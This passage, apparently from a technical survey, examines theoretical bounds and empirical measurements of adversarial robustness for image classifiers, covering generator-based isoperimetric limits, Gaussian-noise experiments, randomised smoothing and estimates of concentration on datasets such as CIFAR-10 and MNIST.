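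Computational difficulty could also protect a classifier in practice, but it leaves the bounds as they are.

The last suggestion is to reduce the number of input dimensions, for example with JPEG compression, coarser pixel values or an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Shafahi and colleagues think this could help if it doesn't raise U_c much or reduce accuracy. But when the adversary changes the image before compression, the compression and classifier together form another classifier on the original cube, and the theorem already covers every such classifier. Compression therefore cannot change the limit, though it can bring a poor network closer to it, as block averaging would for enlarged MNIST. Attackers had already broken some auto-encoder defences by the time Shafahi and colleagues wrote.

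## Images generated from Gaussian latent vectors

The density bound gives no limit when the images of a class lie on a low-dimensional surface inside the cube. Fawzi and colleagues avoid this by describing the data with a generative model, a neural network g that turns a random latent vector z into an image g(z). In most such models, z is standard Gaussian and has far fewer coordinates than the image. The Gaussian inequality applies to z, and because g is smooth, it also gives a bound for the images.

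### From latent vectors to images

Suppose that g has Lipschitz constant L, so moving z by η/L moves the image g(z) by at most η. A classifier f of images gives each z the label f(g(z)). As with the map from Gaussian vectors to the cube, if z lies within η/L of a vector with another label, then g(z) lies within η of an image with another label.

Let pᵢ be the share of generated images that f labels i, and let aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ). The earlier prediction-change bound, applied to z with a step of η/L, then shows that the share of images within η of a change of label is at least

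Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + η/L) − Φ(aᵢ)].

This is the main theorem of Fawzi and colleagues for a Lipschitz generator. The general version allows any norm on images and replaces η/L with ω⁻¹(η), where ω is any increasing function such that the image moves by at most ω(t) when z moves by t.

The number of pixels does not appear in the bound. Suppose we rescale the images so that their typical norm equals that of z, which is about √d for a d-dimensional latent space. If there are two equally likely labels, most images are then within 2L of a change of label. With L = 1, that distance is 20% of the typical norm for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. A high latent dimension therefore makes the limit severe only if L grows more slowly than √d.

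With ten equally likely labels, each aᵢ is 1.28. For a quarter of the latent vectors to be at risk, each term of the sum must contribute 0.025, so Φ(1.28 + t) = 0.925 and t = 0.158. When d = 100, this distance is 0.016 of the typical norm of z. No classifier can attain t = 0.158, because the summed bound is never exact for three or more labels. If z is labelled by the largest of ten latent coordinates, a quarter of the latent vectors are at risk at a distance of about 0.127.

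Fawzi and colleagues also give a simpler formula for five or more equally likely labels, but one factor has η where the proof requires ω⁻¹(η). For ten labels and L = 10, the printed formula puts at least 99.999% of images within 10 of a change of label, while the corrected formula gives 75% and the full sum gives 89%. If g(z) = 10z and the label is set by the largest of ten coordinates, about 6% of images have no change of label within 10, so the printed formula is false.

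### In-distribution and unconstrained perturbations

In the proof, the image with a different label is one that g can generate. Fawzi and colleagues call the distance from x to the nearest such image the in-distribution robustness of x. The unconstrained robustness is the distance to the nearest image with a different label, whether or not g can generate it. Ordinary attacks try to find this image. The unconstrained robustness can't exceed the in-distribution robustness, so the theorem's upper bound applies to both.

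A classifier f may be far more fragile outside the generated images than on them, but a simple change removes most of the difference. The modified classifier labels any image x′ by finding the nearest generated image y and returning f(y), so it agrees with f on generated images.

Suppose x is a generated image and the modified classifier labels x′ differently from x. Since y is the generated image nearest to x′, it is at least as close to x′ as x is. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to y is at most twice the distance from x to x′. But f(y) differs from f(x), so the distance from x to y is at least the in-distribution robustness of f at x. The unconstrained robustness of the modified classifier is therefore at least half the in-distribution robustness of f.

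Therefore, a limit valid for every classifier can be at most twice as strict for unconstrained perturbations as the best such limit for in-distribution perturbations. The construction is harder to use in practice, because it requires searching the latent space for every input.

### Shared perturbations and approximate generators

Attackers often find that a perturbation made for one classifier also fools another. Fawzi and colleagues prove that common perturbations exist for two classifiers f and h that disagree on at most a share δ of generated images, provided that f gives no label to more than 1/2 − δ of them. For a Lipschitz generator, at least a share

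1 − √(π/2) e^(−(η/L)²/2) − 2δ

of images have a single perturbation of size at most η that changes both labels.

For each label i, the proof expands the set of latent vectors that neither classifier labels i. This set has measure at least 1/2, so its expansion covers most of the space. Any vector in the expansion that both classifiers label i is close to a vector that neither labels i. The difference between the images generated from these two vectors is the shared perturbation. Removing the vectors on which the classifiers disagree lowers the probability bound by at most 2δ in total.

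If two classifiers each have a 5% error rate, they disagree on at most 10% of images. The theorem then guarantees a shared perturbation of size 3L for at least 79% of images. In practice, an attack on f finds a perturbation that also works on h, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The shared perturbation may also change the two classifiers' outputs to different labels.

Another theorem allows for generators that only approximate the real data. Suppose that one can turn the distribution of generated images into that of real images by moving them a mean distance of δ. For a Lipschitz generator, the mean unconstrained robustness on real images is then at most

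L Σᵢ [φ(aᵢ) − aᵢΦ(−aᵢ)] + δ.

With ten equally likely labels this is 0.47L + δ. The proof pairs each real image with a generated one. If f gives the two images different labels, the generated image serves as the adversarial example. Otherwise the adversary moves to the generated image and from there to the nearest image that f labels differently. The result is useful only if δ is small compared with the perturbations of interest, and Fawzi and colleagues did not estimate δ for their generators.

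### The 2018 experiments

Fawzi and colleagues tested the bounds on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. For each dataset, they trained DCGAN, an early convolutional image generator, with 100 latent coordinates. The table gives the distance within which the label changes for a quarter of the generated images, divided by the typical norm in the same space.

| Dataset and classifier | Error rate | Latent space | In-distribution | Unconstrained |
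|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVHN: upper bound** | | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Two-layer LeNet | 11% | 0.0061 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.0061 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.0066 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| **CIFAR-10: upper bound** | | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

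In latent space, the measured distances are within a factor of 2.6 of the bound for SVHN and about 6 for CIFAR-10. The gap is wider for images. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, the in-distribution bound is about 12 times the measured distance. A factor of 2.6 is already present in latent space, and the remaining factor of about 4.4 comes from the estimate of the generator's smoothness. The gap for the adversarially trained network is also about 12, but the larger factor, 4.4, is present in latent space. Under unconstrained attacks, the measured distance for the same network is only a fiftieth of the bound.

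To estimate smoothness, Fawzi and colleagues sampled 100 latent vectors z and used gradient ascent to find how far the image could move when z moved by a given distance. They then allowed for a small share of vectors with larger movements. They note that this estimate can be too cautious, because the nearest change of label may lie in a direction in which the image changes slowly. But gradient ascent can also miss the largest movement, which would make the bound too low, so the values 0.36 and 0.10 are estimates rather than guaranteed limits.

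Fawzi and colleagues also suggest that the ratio of in-distribution to unconstrained robustness approaches two as classifiers become more complex. On SVHN, the ratio falls from 8.5 for LeNet to 2.2 for ResNet-101. CIFAR-10 doesn't follow this pattern, since the ratio is 21 for VGG and about 30 for the ordinary Wide ResNet. The theorem doesn't imply the pattern either, because the factor of two applies to the nearest-neighbour classifier and not to trained networks.

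### Separated classes

The premise that one smooth generator produces every class is weak. A continuous path in latent space from a cat to a dog gives a continuous path of images, so the generator must produce images in between. If real data contains almost no such images, the generator's output has to change very quickly along that part of the path, which requires a large L.

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, made this precise. They prove the same transfer inequality for a single set and use it in the opposite direction, to find how large L must be for given data. If the data consists of disconnected pieces, no Lipschitz generator can reproduce it exactly. For two equally likely Gaussian classes with standard deviation σ and means a distance D apart,

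L ≥ σ exp(D²/(8σ²)).

In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with means 10σ apart, L must be at least 268,000σ. The generator theorem then guarantees only that half of the points are within about 180,000σ of a change of label, although the median distance for the best classifier is 5σ.

The bound is so loose because L depends only on the steepest part of the generator. In this example, the generator with the smallest possible L has slope 268,000σ midway between the classes, but only about 1.6σ at a typical latent vector. The middle half of the gap is 5σ wide but contains only 0.6% of the data, so a latent step of 0.016 crosses it.

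Fawzi and colleagues allow for jumps by letting ω(0) be positive. Their bound then gives no information about perturbations smaller than the jump, which may include every perturbation that people would ignore.

Trained generators often fail to change sharply enough between separate groups of data. Salmona and colleagues trained three kinds of model on 50,000 numbers drawn from two normal distributions with means −10 and 10 and standard deviation 1. The variational auto-encoder (VAE), which learns its generator together with an encoder, produced many values between the two groups. The generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains its generator against a network trained to detect generated data, avoided the gap but missed parts of both groups. A diffusion model, which turns noise into data over many steps, reproduced both groups well. As the groups moved further apart, the Lipschitz constants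 of the VAE and the GAN fell far below the value needed for an exact fit.

Developers also limit L to keep training stable. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (2022) cites SAGAN and BigGAN as large image generators with this constraint. A small L makes the robustness bound stricter for generated images but makes the generator less able to reproduce separated classes. The bound may therefore depend on images that blend classes and do not occur in the real data.

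### One generator for each class

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, give each class i its own generator gᵢ, so no generator has to cross from one class to another. They also replace the global Lipschitz constant with a local one. For all but a share δ of latent vectors, gᵢ may stretch distances by at most Lᵢ within a latent radius r. Under the error-region definition, a classifier with error rate eᵢ on class i then has an error within ε for at least a share

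Σᵢ pᵢ Φ(Φ⁻¹(eᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ) − δ

of images, where pᵢ is now the true share of class i and ε/Lᵢ is at most r. The proof applies the Gaussian inequality to the errors within each class. With ε/Lᵢ = 1 and a 5% error rate on every class, at most about 74% of images can be safe, plus δ.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the constants for a conditional GAN trained on MNIST and for BigGAN on ten ImageNet classes similar to those of CIFAR-10. Their estimates include 7.8 for the digit 3 and 10.3 for the digit 4 with the MNIST model, and 10.4 for hartebeests and 14.5 for jeeps with BigGAN. A single generator for all of MNIST had a constant of 27.

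They describe the bound of Fawzi and colleagues for this single generator as vacuous for ε below 3. The simple exponential formula is vacuous in that range, but the sum over ten equally likely labels puts 18% of images within a distance of 3 from a label change. At the same ε, the conditional theorem puts only 2.8% of generated MNIST images at risk. Its figure is lower because it starts from a 1.5% error rate instead of the 90% of latent space with other labels, and because it does not count label changes that pass through blended images.

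The next table compares the conditional limits with the best of the classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on generated images to resist ℓ2 attacks.

| Generated data | ε | Best accuracy under attack | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 94.8% | 98.2% |
| MNIST | 2 | 83.5% | 97.8% |
| MNIST | 3 | 58.9% | 97.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 1 | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 2 | 49.1% | 81.8% |
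| Ten ImageNet classes | 3 | 27.8% | 80.0% |

On the ImageNet classes, an attack of size 3 lowers the accuracy of the best classifier by 56 percentage points. The theorem accounts for only 5 of those points, a drop from 85% to 80%.

These limits assume an error rate of at least 1.5% on every MNIST class and 15% on every ImageNet class. If only the average error rate is fixed, a classifier can concentrate its errors in a few classes, where they expand less. For the ImageNet classes at ε = 3, this raises the limit from 80% to about 84%.

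The estimates of Lᵢ are also too low, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They tried 2,000 random steps around each latent vector and used the largest stretch as the estimate. In about 100 dimensions, even the best aligned of these steps has only about a third of its length along any given direction. If one direction dominates the change in the image, the estimate is about a third of the true constant. A larger constant would raise the limits further above what the trained classifiers achieve.

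To see whether better classifiers might exist, Zhang and colleagues attacked the same networks with in-distribution perturbations. They searched for a latent vector whose image was close to the original but misclassified. The networks were much more robust to these attacks than to unconstrained ones, and on the ImageNet classes their accuracy came close to the theoretical limit.

Under the error-region definition, some classifier can achieve the same robustness against unconstrained attacks by keeping the network's errors on generated images and giving the correct label everywhere else. There is no factor of two, because a label change outside the generated images no longer counts if the new label is correct. The argument works only if images of different classes are more than ε apart, because the in-distribution attack stays within one class.

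This suggests that much more robust classifiers exist, but the latent search can miss adversarial examples, so the measured in-distribution robustness may be too high. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recent claims that adversarial examples are inevitable do not apply to real image distributions. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that isoperimetry explains little of the networks' weakness on images from these two generators.

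### Diffusion and flow models

Diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs as image generators, start from Gaussian noise and remove it in many steps, often adding a little fresh noise at each one. *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (Tam and Dunson, 2025) treats the whole process as one Lipschitz map from a long Gaussian vector that contains all the noise. The paper uses this map to show that these models cannot produce heavy-tailed data, but the robustness argument needs only the map's Lipschitz constant.

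That constant is a product over the steps. If each of 1,000 steps can stretch distances by 1%, the product is about 21,000, and the robustness bound is useless. Salmona and colleagues suggest that this accumulation also lets diffusion models separate classes with a fairly smooth network, because the sampler applies the network many times.

The bound would be much stronger if no sampling step increased distances. *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (Ghane, Bao and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under this condition, the images of each class inherit Gaussian concentration, up to a small failure probability. The printed tail bound omits the standard deviation t₀ of the starting noise. Distances scale with t₀, which must be large for the noise to hide the image, so the resulting limit on robustness may still be weak.

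Ghane and colleagues support the assumption with a diffusion model trained on 64 × 64 ImageNet images, in which the norm of the sample fell at every step. This is not enough, because a step can shrink norms and still move points apart. For example, a step that sends 10.0 to 5 and 10.1 to −5 roughly halves the size of both numbers but increases the distance between them from 0.1 to 10. They also report that samples from independent starting points end up much closer together than they began, but the theorem also concerns points that start close together. They leave a proof of the assumption for future work.

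Flow-matching models move noise to data along a velocity field from time 0 to time 1. If the field has Lipschitz constant Λ(t) at time t, the map from noise to data stretches distances by a factor of at most exp(∫₀¹ Λ(t) dt). *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (2025) identifies some distributions for which Λ stays bounded, and describes this class as a toy example to build on.

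In a more general setting, *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (2026) bounds Λ(t) by a multiple of 1/(1 − t). The integral of this bound up to t = 1 is infinite, so it gives no finite L for finished images. Even if the multiple is 1 and generation stops at t = 0.999, the bound still allows distances to stretch by a factor of 1,000. The true map may be much smoother, but a useful robustness limit would require a better estimate of how much it stretches distances near typical images.

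## Tests on trained image classifiers and image datasets

The bounds for generated images are only as reliable as the generator and the estimate of its smoothness. Researchers have since tested the isoperimetric argument without a generator, either by adding Gaussian noise to real photographs, which makes the data Gaussian by construction, or by estimating the concentration function directly from collections of images.

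### Noisy copies of one image

Ford, Gilmer, Carlini and Cubuk took the first approach in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They start from a correctly classified image x₀ and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The noisy copies have exactly the distribution that the Gaussian inequality requires, whatever the image or network. Ford and colleagues assume that the noise leaves the true label unchanged, so the error set consists of all inputs that the network labels differently from x₀. If the network mislabels a fraction μ of the copies, the median distance from a copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

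Ford and colleagues tested five networks, three on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. For each dataset, one network was trained normally and another was trained on images with added noise of up to σ = 0.4. The fifth was an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Madry and colleagues had published. For each test image, Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies and ran a 200-step gradient attack on each copy. They recorded the distance to the nearest error the attack found and took the median.

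The median distances were close to the bound for all five networks, both when σ was fixed at 0.1 for images with different error rates and when σ was chosen for each image to give an error rate of 1%. If the measured distances are accurate, improving the shape of a network's error set without changing its error rate in noise would increase these distances only slightly. Adversarial training moved errors farther from the noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images, mainly by lowering the error rate in noise. For a network already near the bound, a large increase in distance is possible only by lowering that rate.

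The theorem ties robustness to a low error rate on noisy copies of images, so it can hold even though adversarial training often makes a network less accurate on clean images.

The attack can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may fall short of the bound by more than the measurements suggest.

A network would need an extremely low error rate on noisy copies to withstand much larger changes to them. With noise of σ = 0.6, a median distance of 5 to the nearest error would require an error rate below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. A change of size 5 is small for an ImageNet photograph. Ford and colleagues searched for the changes of a given size that most reduced a standard measure of visual similarity, and those smaller than 5 were barely perceptible.

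Trained networks are far from such error rates. A CIFAR-10 network trained on images with noise of σ = 0.15 correctly labelled 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Another network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, mislabelled at least 0.1% of the noisy copies for about 40% of test images. For each of those images, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.31 of an error.

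### The clean image

Attackers usually start from the clean photograph x₀, for which the inequality gives no bound. Ford and colleagues therefore used the formula for linear classifiers as an approximation. Under this formula, the distance from x₀ to the nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the error rate under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the distance is 0.23.

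For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the standard deviation σ of Gaussian noise at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error within ℓ2 distance 1 of the clean image. For most images, the distance to this error was close to that predicted for a linear classifier with the same error rate in noise. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. They conclude that the observed error rates in noise are enough to explain why adversarial examples are so close, without any unusual property of the decision boundary.

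The approximation can be poor for individual images. In one ImageNet example with σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024. A linear classifier with an error that close would mislabel 38% of the noisy copies.

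In a CIFAR-10 example, the nearest error found was at a distance of 0.159, farther than the paper's prediction of 0.081. The paper gives this prediction for σ = 0.04 and an error rate of 0.21%, but the formula gives 0.115 for those values. An error rate of 2.1% would give 0.081, so the printed rate may have a misplaced decimal point.

The clearest exception is an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues trained adversarially. It resists small ℓ∞ attacks but is less accurate than an ordinary network on noisy images (78.2% compared with 96.9% at σ = 0.3).

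Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network's apparent thresholding of pixel values. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, and the clean image contains only those values. Changing every pixel by up to 0.49 then has no effect. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, however, pushes about 5% of the pixels across the threshold, or 37 of the 784 in an MNIST image. The clean image is therefore robust to small changes, but many of its noisy copies are not. The theorem still applies to the copies. If the network misclassifies 21.8% of them, at least half lie within 0.23 of an error.

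Ford and colleagues recommend checking new defences by measuring their accuracy in noise, which is much easier to measure than the distance to the nearest error. They applied the check to several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing. These defences had made gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the nearby errors, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The MNIST network shows that a defence can fail this check and still resist small attacks, so failing is a reason to doubt a defence but does not prove that it is ineffective.

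The connection with noise does not hold for every kind of image corruption. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe contrast change, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

### Randomised smoothing

A different use of Gaussian noise gives a guarantee for the clean image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier by taking a vote. To label x, the smoothed classifier chooses the label that a base classifier f gives most often to noisy copies of x. If that label has probability p above 1/2, no change of ℓ2 size below

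σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote.

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also gave the optimum for two Gaussian classes. Let S be the set of inputs to which f gives the winning label. Noise centred at x lands in S with probability p. An adversary who moves x by a vector δ of length r shifts the centre of the noise by δ. Among all sets that had probability p before the shift, the one with the lowest probability afterwards is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its new probability is

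Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This is above 1/2 whenever r is below σΦ⁻¹(p), so the winning label keeps its majority whatever the shape of S. If f is a linear classifier with two labels, the vote changes at exactly this distance, so we cannot guarantee a larger radius from p and σ alone.

The half-space is the worst case for the vote, although it is the best case for the robustness of individual noisy copies. Let E be the set of inputs with any other label, which has probability 1 − p. Any noisy copy that lands in E after a shift of length r must have been within r of E before it, so the probability of E after the shift is at most the measure of the expansion E_r. The half-space value Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) + r/σ) lies between these two quantities, because no shift of length r can give E a higher probability, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and E_r cannot have a lower measure, by the isoperimetric inequality. An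 adversary attacking the vote has to move all the noisy copies in the same direction, rather than choosing a direction for each one as it could when attacking them individually.

We have to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, which limits the radius we can certify. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.993%, which certifies a radius of 3.8σ. A larger σ would extend the radius but make the base classifier less accurate. When Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks, each at the noise level used to train it, accuracy was 90.4% at σ = 0.075, 77.5% at σ = 0.15 and 62.2% at σ = 0.25.

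The guarantee is also weak for the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows changes of ℓ2 size up to 1.74 to a CIFAR-10 image. Certifying that radius with σ = 0.25 would require that fewer than two in a trillion noisy copies of the image receive another label.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes the Gaussian smoothing result to other kinds of noise. Each guarantee combines a distance between noise distributions with a function that converts a vote share into a safe distance.

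### Estimating concentration from a sample

The noise experiments use copies of a single image. For the photographs themselves, the relevant quantity is the intrinsic robustness, 1 − h(α, ε). No formula for h is known for photographs, but *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for estimating h from a sample.

Searching over all possible sets would give a misleading estimate of h. Suppose the error set is the union of tiny balls around 5% of the sampled images. It contains 5% of the sample, and expanding it slightly would usually reach no other sampled image, so we would estimate that h is 5% for any dataset. But the balls would contain almost no new images, so the set's true measure would be close to zero.

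Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore search a restricted family of sets. The sets and their expansions must be simple enough that all their measures can be estimated from one sample to within a small error δ. With high probability, the estimate for α then lies between the family's true values at α − δ and α + δ, with a further margin of δ on each side. They also tried sets defined by a neural network, without such a guarantee, but the results generalised poorly to new images.

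The estimate uses unions of T balls for ℓ2 distance and everything outside a union of T boxes for ℓ∞ distance. As T grows, these families can approximate any set. The estimate converges to the true h if h is continuous at α and the number of samples grows at least as fast as T⁴.

The convergence theorem assumes that we can find the best set in each family, which is too hard in practice. For ℓ∞, Mahloujifar and colleagues use the following heuristic:

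1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour and keep those in the densest areas.
2. Group these images into T clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Enlarge every box by ε and take everything outside the enlarged boxes as the error set. Images inside the original boxes are then safe from attacks of size ε.
4. Adjust the number of images kept in the first step until the error set has measure at least α and its expansion is as small as possible.

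For ℓ2, the method adds one ball at a time, each centred on a training image. At each step it adds the ball that gains the fewest images when expanded.

Apart from sampling error, any set the search finds gives an upper bound on h, and so a lower bound on the intrinsic robustness. A better search can only raise that lower bound. On CIFAR-10, the box search found a set of measure 5.9% that grew to 18.1% under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, so the intrinsic robustness is at least about 82%. For ℓ2 changes of size 0.49, the ball search found a set that grew from 5.1% to only 5.8%.

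Mahloujifar and colleagues also compared their sets with trained networks of similar accuracy. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Madry and colleagues mislabels 12.7% of clean images and 53.0% of images under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. Their search found a set that grew from 14.2% to 29.2% of images when expanded by the same distance. The corresponding MNIST network's error rises from 1.2% to 10.7% at ε = 0.3, and the search found a set that grew from 1.35% to 8.3%. Mahloujifar and colleagues took this as evidence that the MNIST network was close to the intrinsic limit, but a better search later found a set that grew much more slowly.

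### Searching over half-spaces

Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with half-spaces. They could then use the formula for the distance to a half-space to count exactly how many images an expansion contains.

To resist ℓ∞ attacks well, a half-space needs a direction along which the images vary widely but small changes to many pixels do not add up to a large movement. The search starts with the principal components, perpendicular directions that account for successively less of the variation in the data. It raises the entries of each component to various powers, keeping their signs, and rescales the result to length 1. Higher powers concentrate the direction on fewer pixels. For each candidate direction, it sets the threshold so that a share α of the training images falls inside the half-space. It then keeps the half-space with the smallest expansion.

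The table compares the two searches on images that neither had used to construct its sets.

| Dataset | Target error rate | ℓ∞ change | Measure after expansion, boxes | Measure after expansion, half-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.4 | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.1 | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 18.9% | 8.0% |
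| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4/255 | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

The sets from the box search often started above the target error rate, so part of the difference comes from their starting size. On SVHN, the box set contained 8.8% of the test images before expansion. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the starting sizes were similar (5.9% and 5.2%), but the half-space grew far less.

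The half-space raises the lower bound on CIFAR-10's intrinsic robustness at 8/255 from about 82% to 93.7%. The upper limit is 95%, because a classifier with a 5% error rate misclassifies 5% of images even without an attack. Isoperimetry thus forces at most about 1.3 percentage points of additional error at this budget. On MNIST, expanding the new set by ε = 0.3 increased its measure from 1.25% to only 1.75%, so the network with 10.7% error under attack is not close to the limit.

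Prescott and colleagues prove that on the order of n log n/δ² images are enough to estimate concentration over half-spaces to within δ. For n = 3,072 and δ = 0.01, this is about 250 million images, ignoring an unknown constant factor, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000. The 93.7% figure does not depend on this theorem, because they measured the final half-space on a separate half of the dataset. That half has 30,000 images, so the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points. The theorem would help show that no other half-space does much better, but there is little room for improvement.

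A simple example suggests why sets can grow so slowly in ℓ∞ distance. Suppose one pixel's value is roughly normal across the dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If an adversary can change every pixel by up to 8/255, the set containing the 5% of images in which this pixel is darkest grows to only 6.4% of the images, because changes to the other pixels do not help. Similar sets exist in any dataset where some pixel varies smoothly over much of its range, so concentration is bound to be weak at this budget.

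These results do not conflict with those of Ford and colleagues. Unlike the noise, photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, so an error set can be far from most photographs.

### From a slowly growing set to a robust classifier

Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these datasets. The evidence is strong against explanations that use only the error rate and the distribution of images. At an error rate of 5%, such explanations can account for an extra 1.3 percentage points of error under attack, while attacks add 40 points to the error of Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

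As Prescott and colleagues acknowledge, the result does not show that training can produce a more robust network. Turning a half-space into a classifier means labelling every image correctly outside it and incorrectly inside it, which requires already knowing the true labels. In the one-pixel example, the classifier would misclassify only the images in which a particular pixel is dark. No ordinary training method would confine a classifier's errors to those images.

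Based on current estimates, overlap between the classes does not seem to explain the vulnerability. Prescott and colleagues report that the transport method of Bhagoji and colleagues, which uses the labels, gives a bound close to zero for ℓ∞ attacks on image datasets.

### Errors on ambiguous images

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, tried to exclude error sets that no reasonable classifier would have. Their example has two equally likely Gaussian classes, and each point's true label is the class with the closer mean. The slowest-growing error set is a half-space in the outer tail of one class, where the labels are easiest to learn. A trained classifier would be more likely to make mistakes near the boundary between the classes.

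Moving the errors next to the true boundary need not change the limit much. Suppose the class means are 10σ apart and the error rate is 1%. An error set in the outer tail grows to 7.3% when expanded by σ. If the errors instead fill the region between the true boundary and a parallel plane 2.95σ away, the same expansion also brings them to 7.3%. The restriction matters more when the classes are closer together, because more of the data then lies near the boundary.

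For real images, Zhang and Evans measure ambiguity with CIFAR-10H, which contains labels from many people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people who chose the dataset's label) + (largest share for any other label).

Label uncertainty is 0 if everyone chooses the dataset's label and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. If nine people in ten choose the dataset's label and the tenth chooses something else, it is 0.2. More than 80% of the test images have a label uncertainty below 0.1, and the average is also below 0.1. Zhang and Evans also examined the leading networks on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The images these networks misclassified had an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23.

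They therefore restricted the search to error sets with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. For networks with an 8% error rate on clean images, they estimated an intrinsic robustness of about 82% at ℓ∞ 8/255, compared with 90% without the restriction. The best RobustBench network in their comparison had a robust accuracy of 66% at a similar error rate. That figure dates from 2021, and newer networks may have narrowed the gap.

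Zhang and Evans's method does not establish an upper limit on robustness, although they describe 82% as the most one can hope for. It searches for a good union of balls or cubes, and a better set would raise the estimate. The earlier box search also gave about 82% for CIFAR-10, at a 5% error rate, before half-spaces raised the figure to 93.7%.

The restriction also applies only to the average score over the error set. A set could consist mostly of clear images from a slowly growing half-space, plus enough ambiguous images to raise the average. If the clear images average 0.1 and the ambiguous ones 0.7, about an eighth of the set has to be ambiguous. At an 8% error rate, that is 1% of all images, and enough are available because about 2% of the test images score above 0.7. The true limit under the restriction could therefore be close to the unrestricted one if the ambiguous part also grows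 slowly.

At the smaller budget of 4/255 and a target error rate of 5%, the restriction lowered the estimate from 93.9% to 92.6%. Nearly half of this drop arises because the restricted set was larger before expansion, at 5.1% of the test images compared with 4.5%. The rest is smaller than the standard deviation of the restricted estimates across five repetitions, which was 1.1 percentage points.

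Ambiguous labels cannot account for all of the failures under attack. A network with 66% robust accuracy fails on 34% of the test images, but fewer than 20% of the images have a label uncertainty of 0.1 or more. The network therefore fails on at least 14% of the test images even though people find their labels clear.

Zhang and Evans also tested letting a classifier decline to label the most ambiguous images. They used an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 89.7% and a robust accuracy of 59.5%. Excluding the 2% of images with a label uncertainty above 0.7 raised these figures to 90.3% and 60.4%. Removing 2% of the images could have raised robust accuracy to 60.7% at most, so attacks had succeeded on almost all of the excluded images. Attacks still succeeded on nearly 40% of the remaining images.
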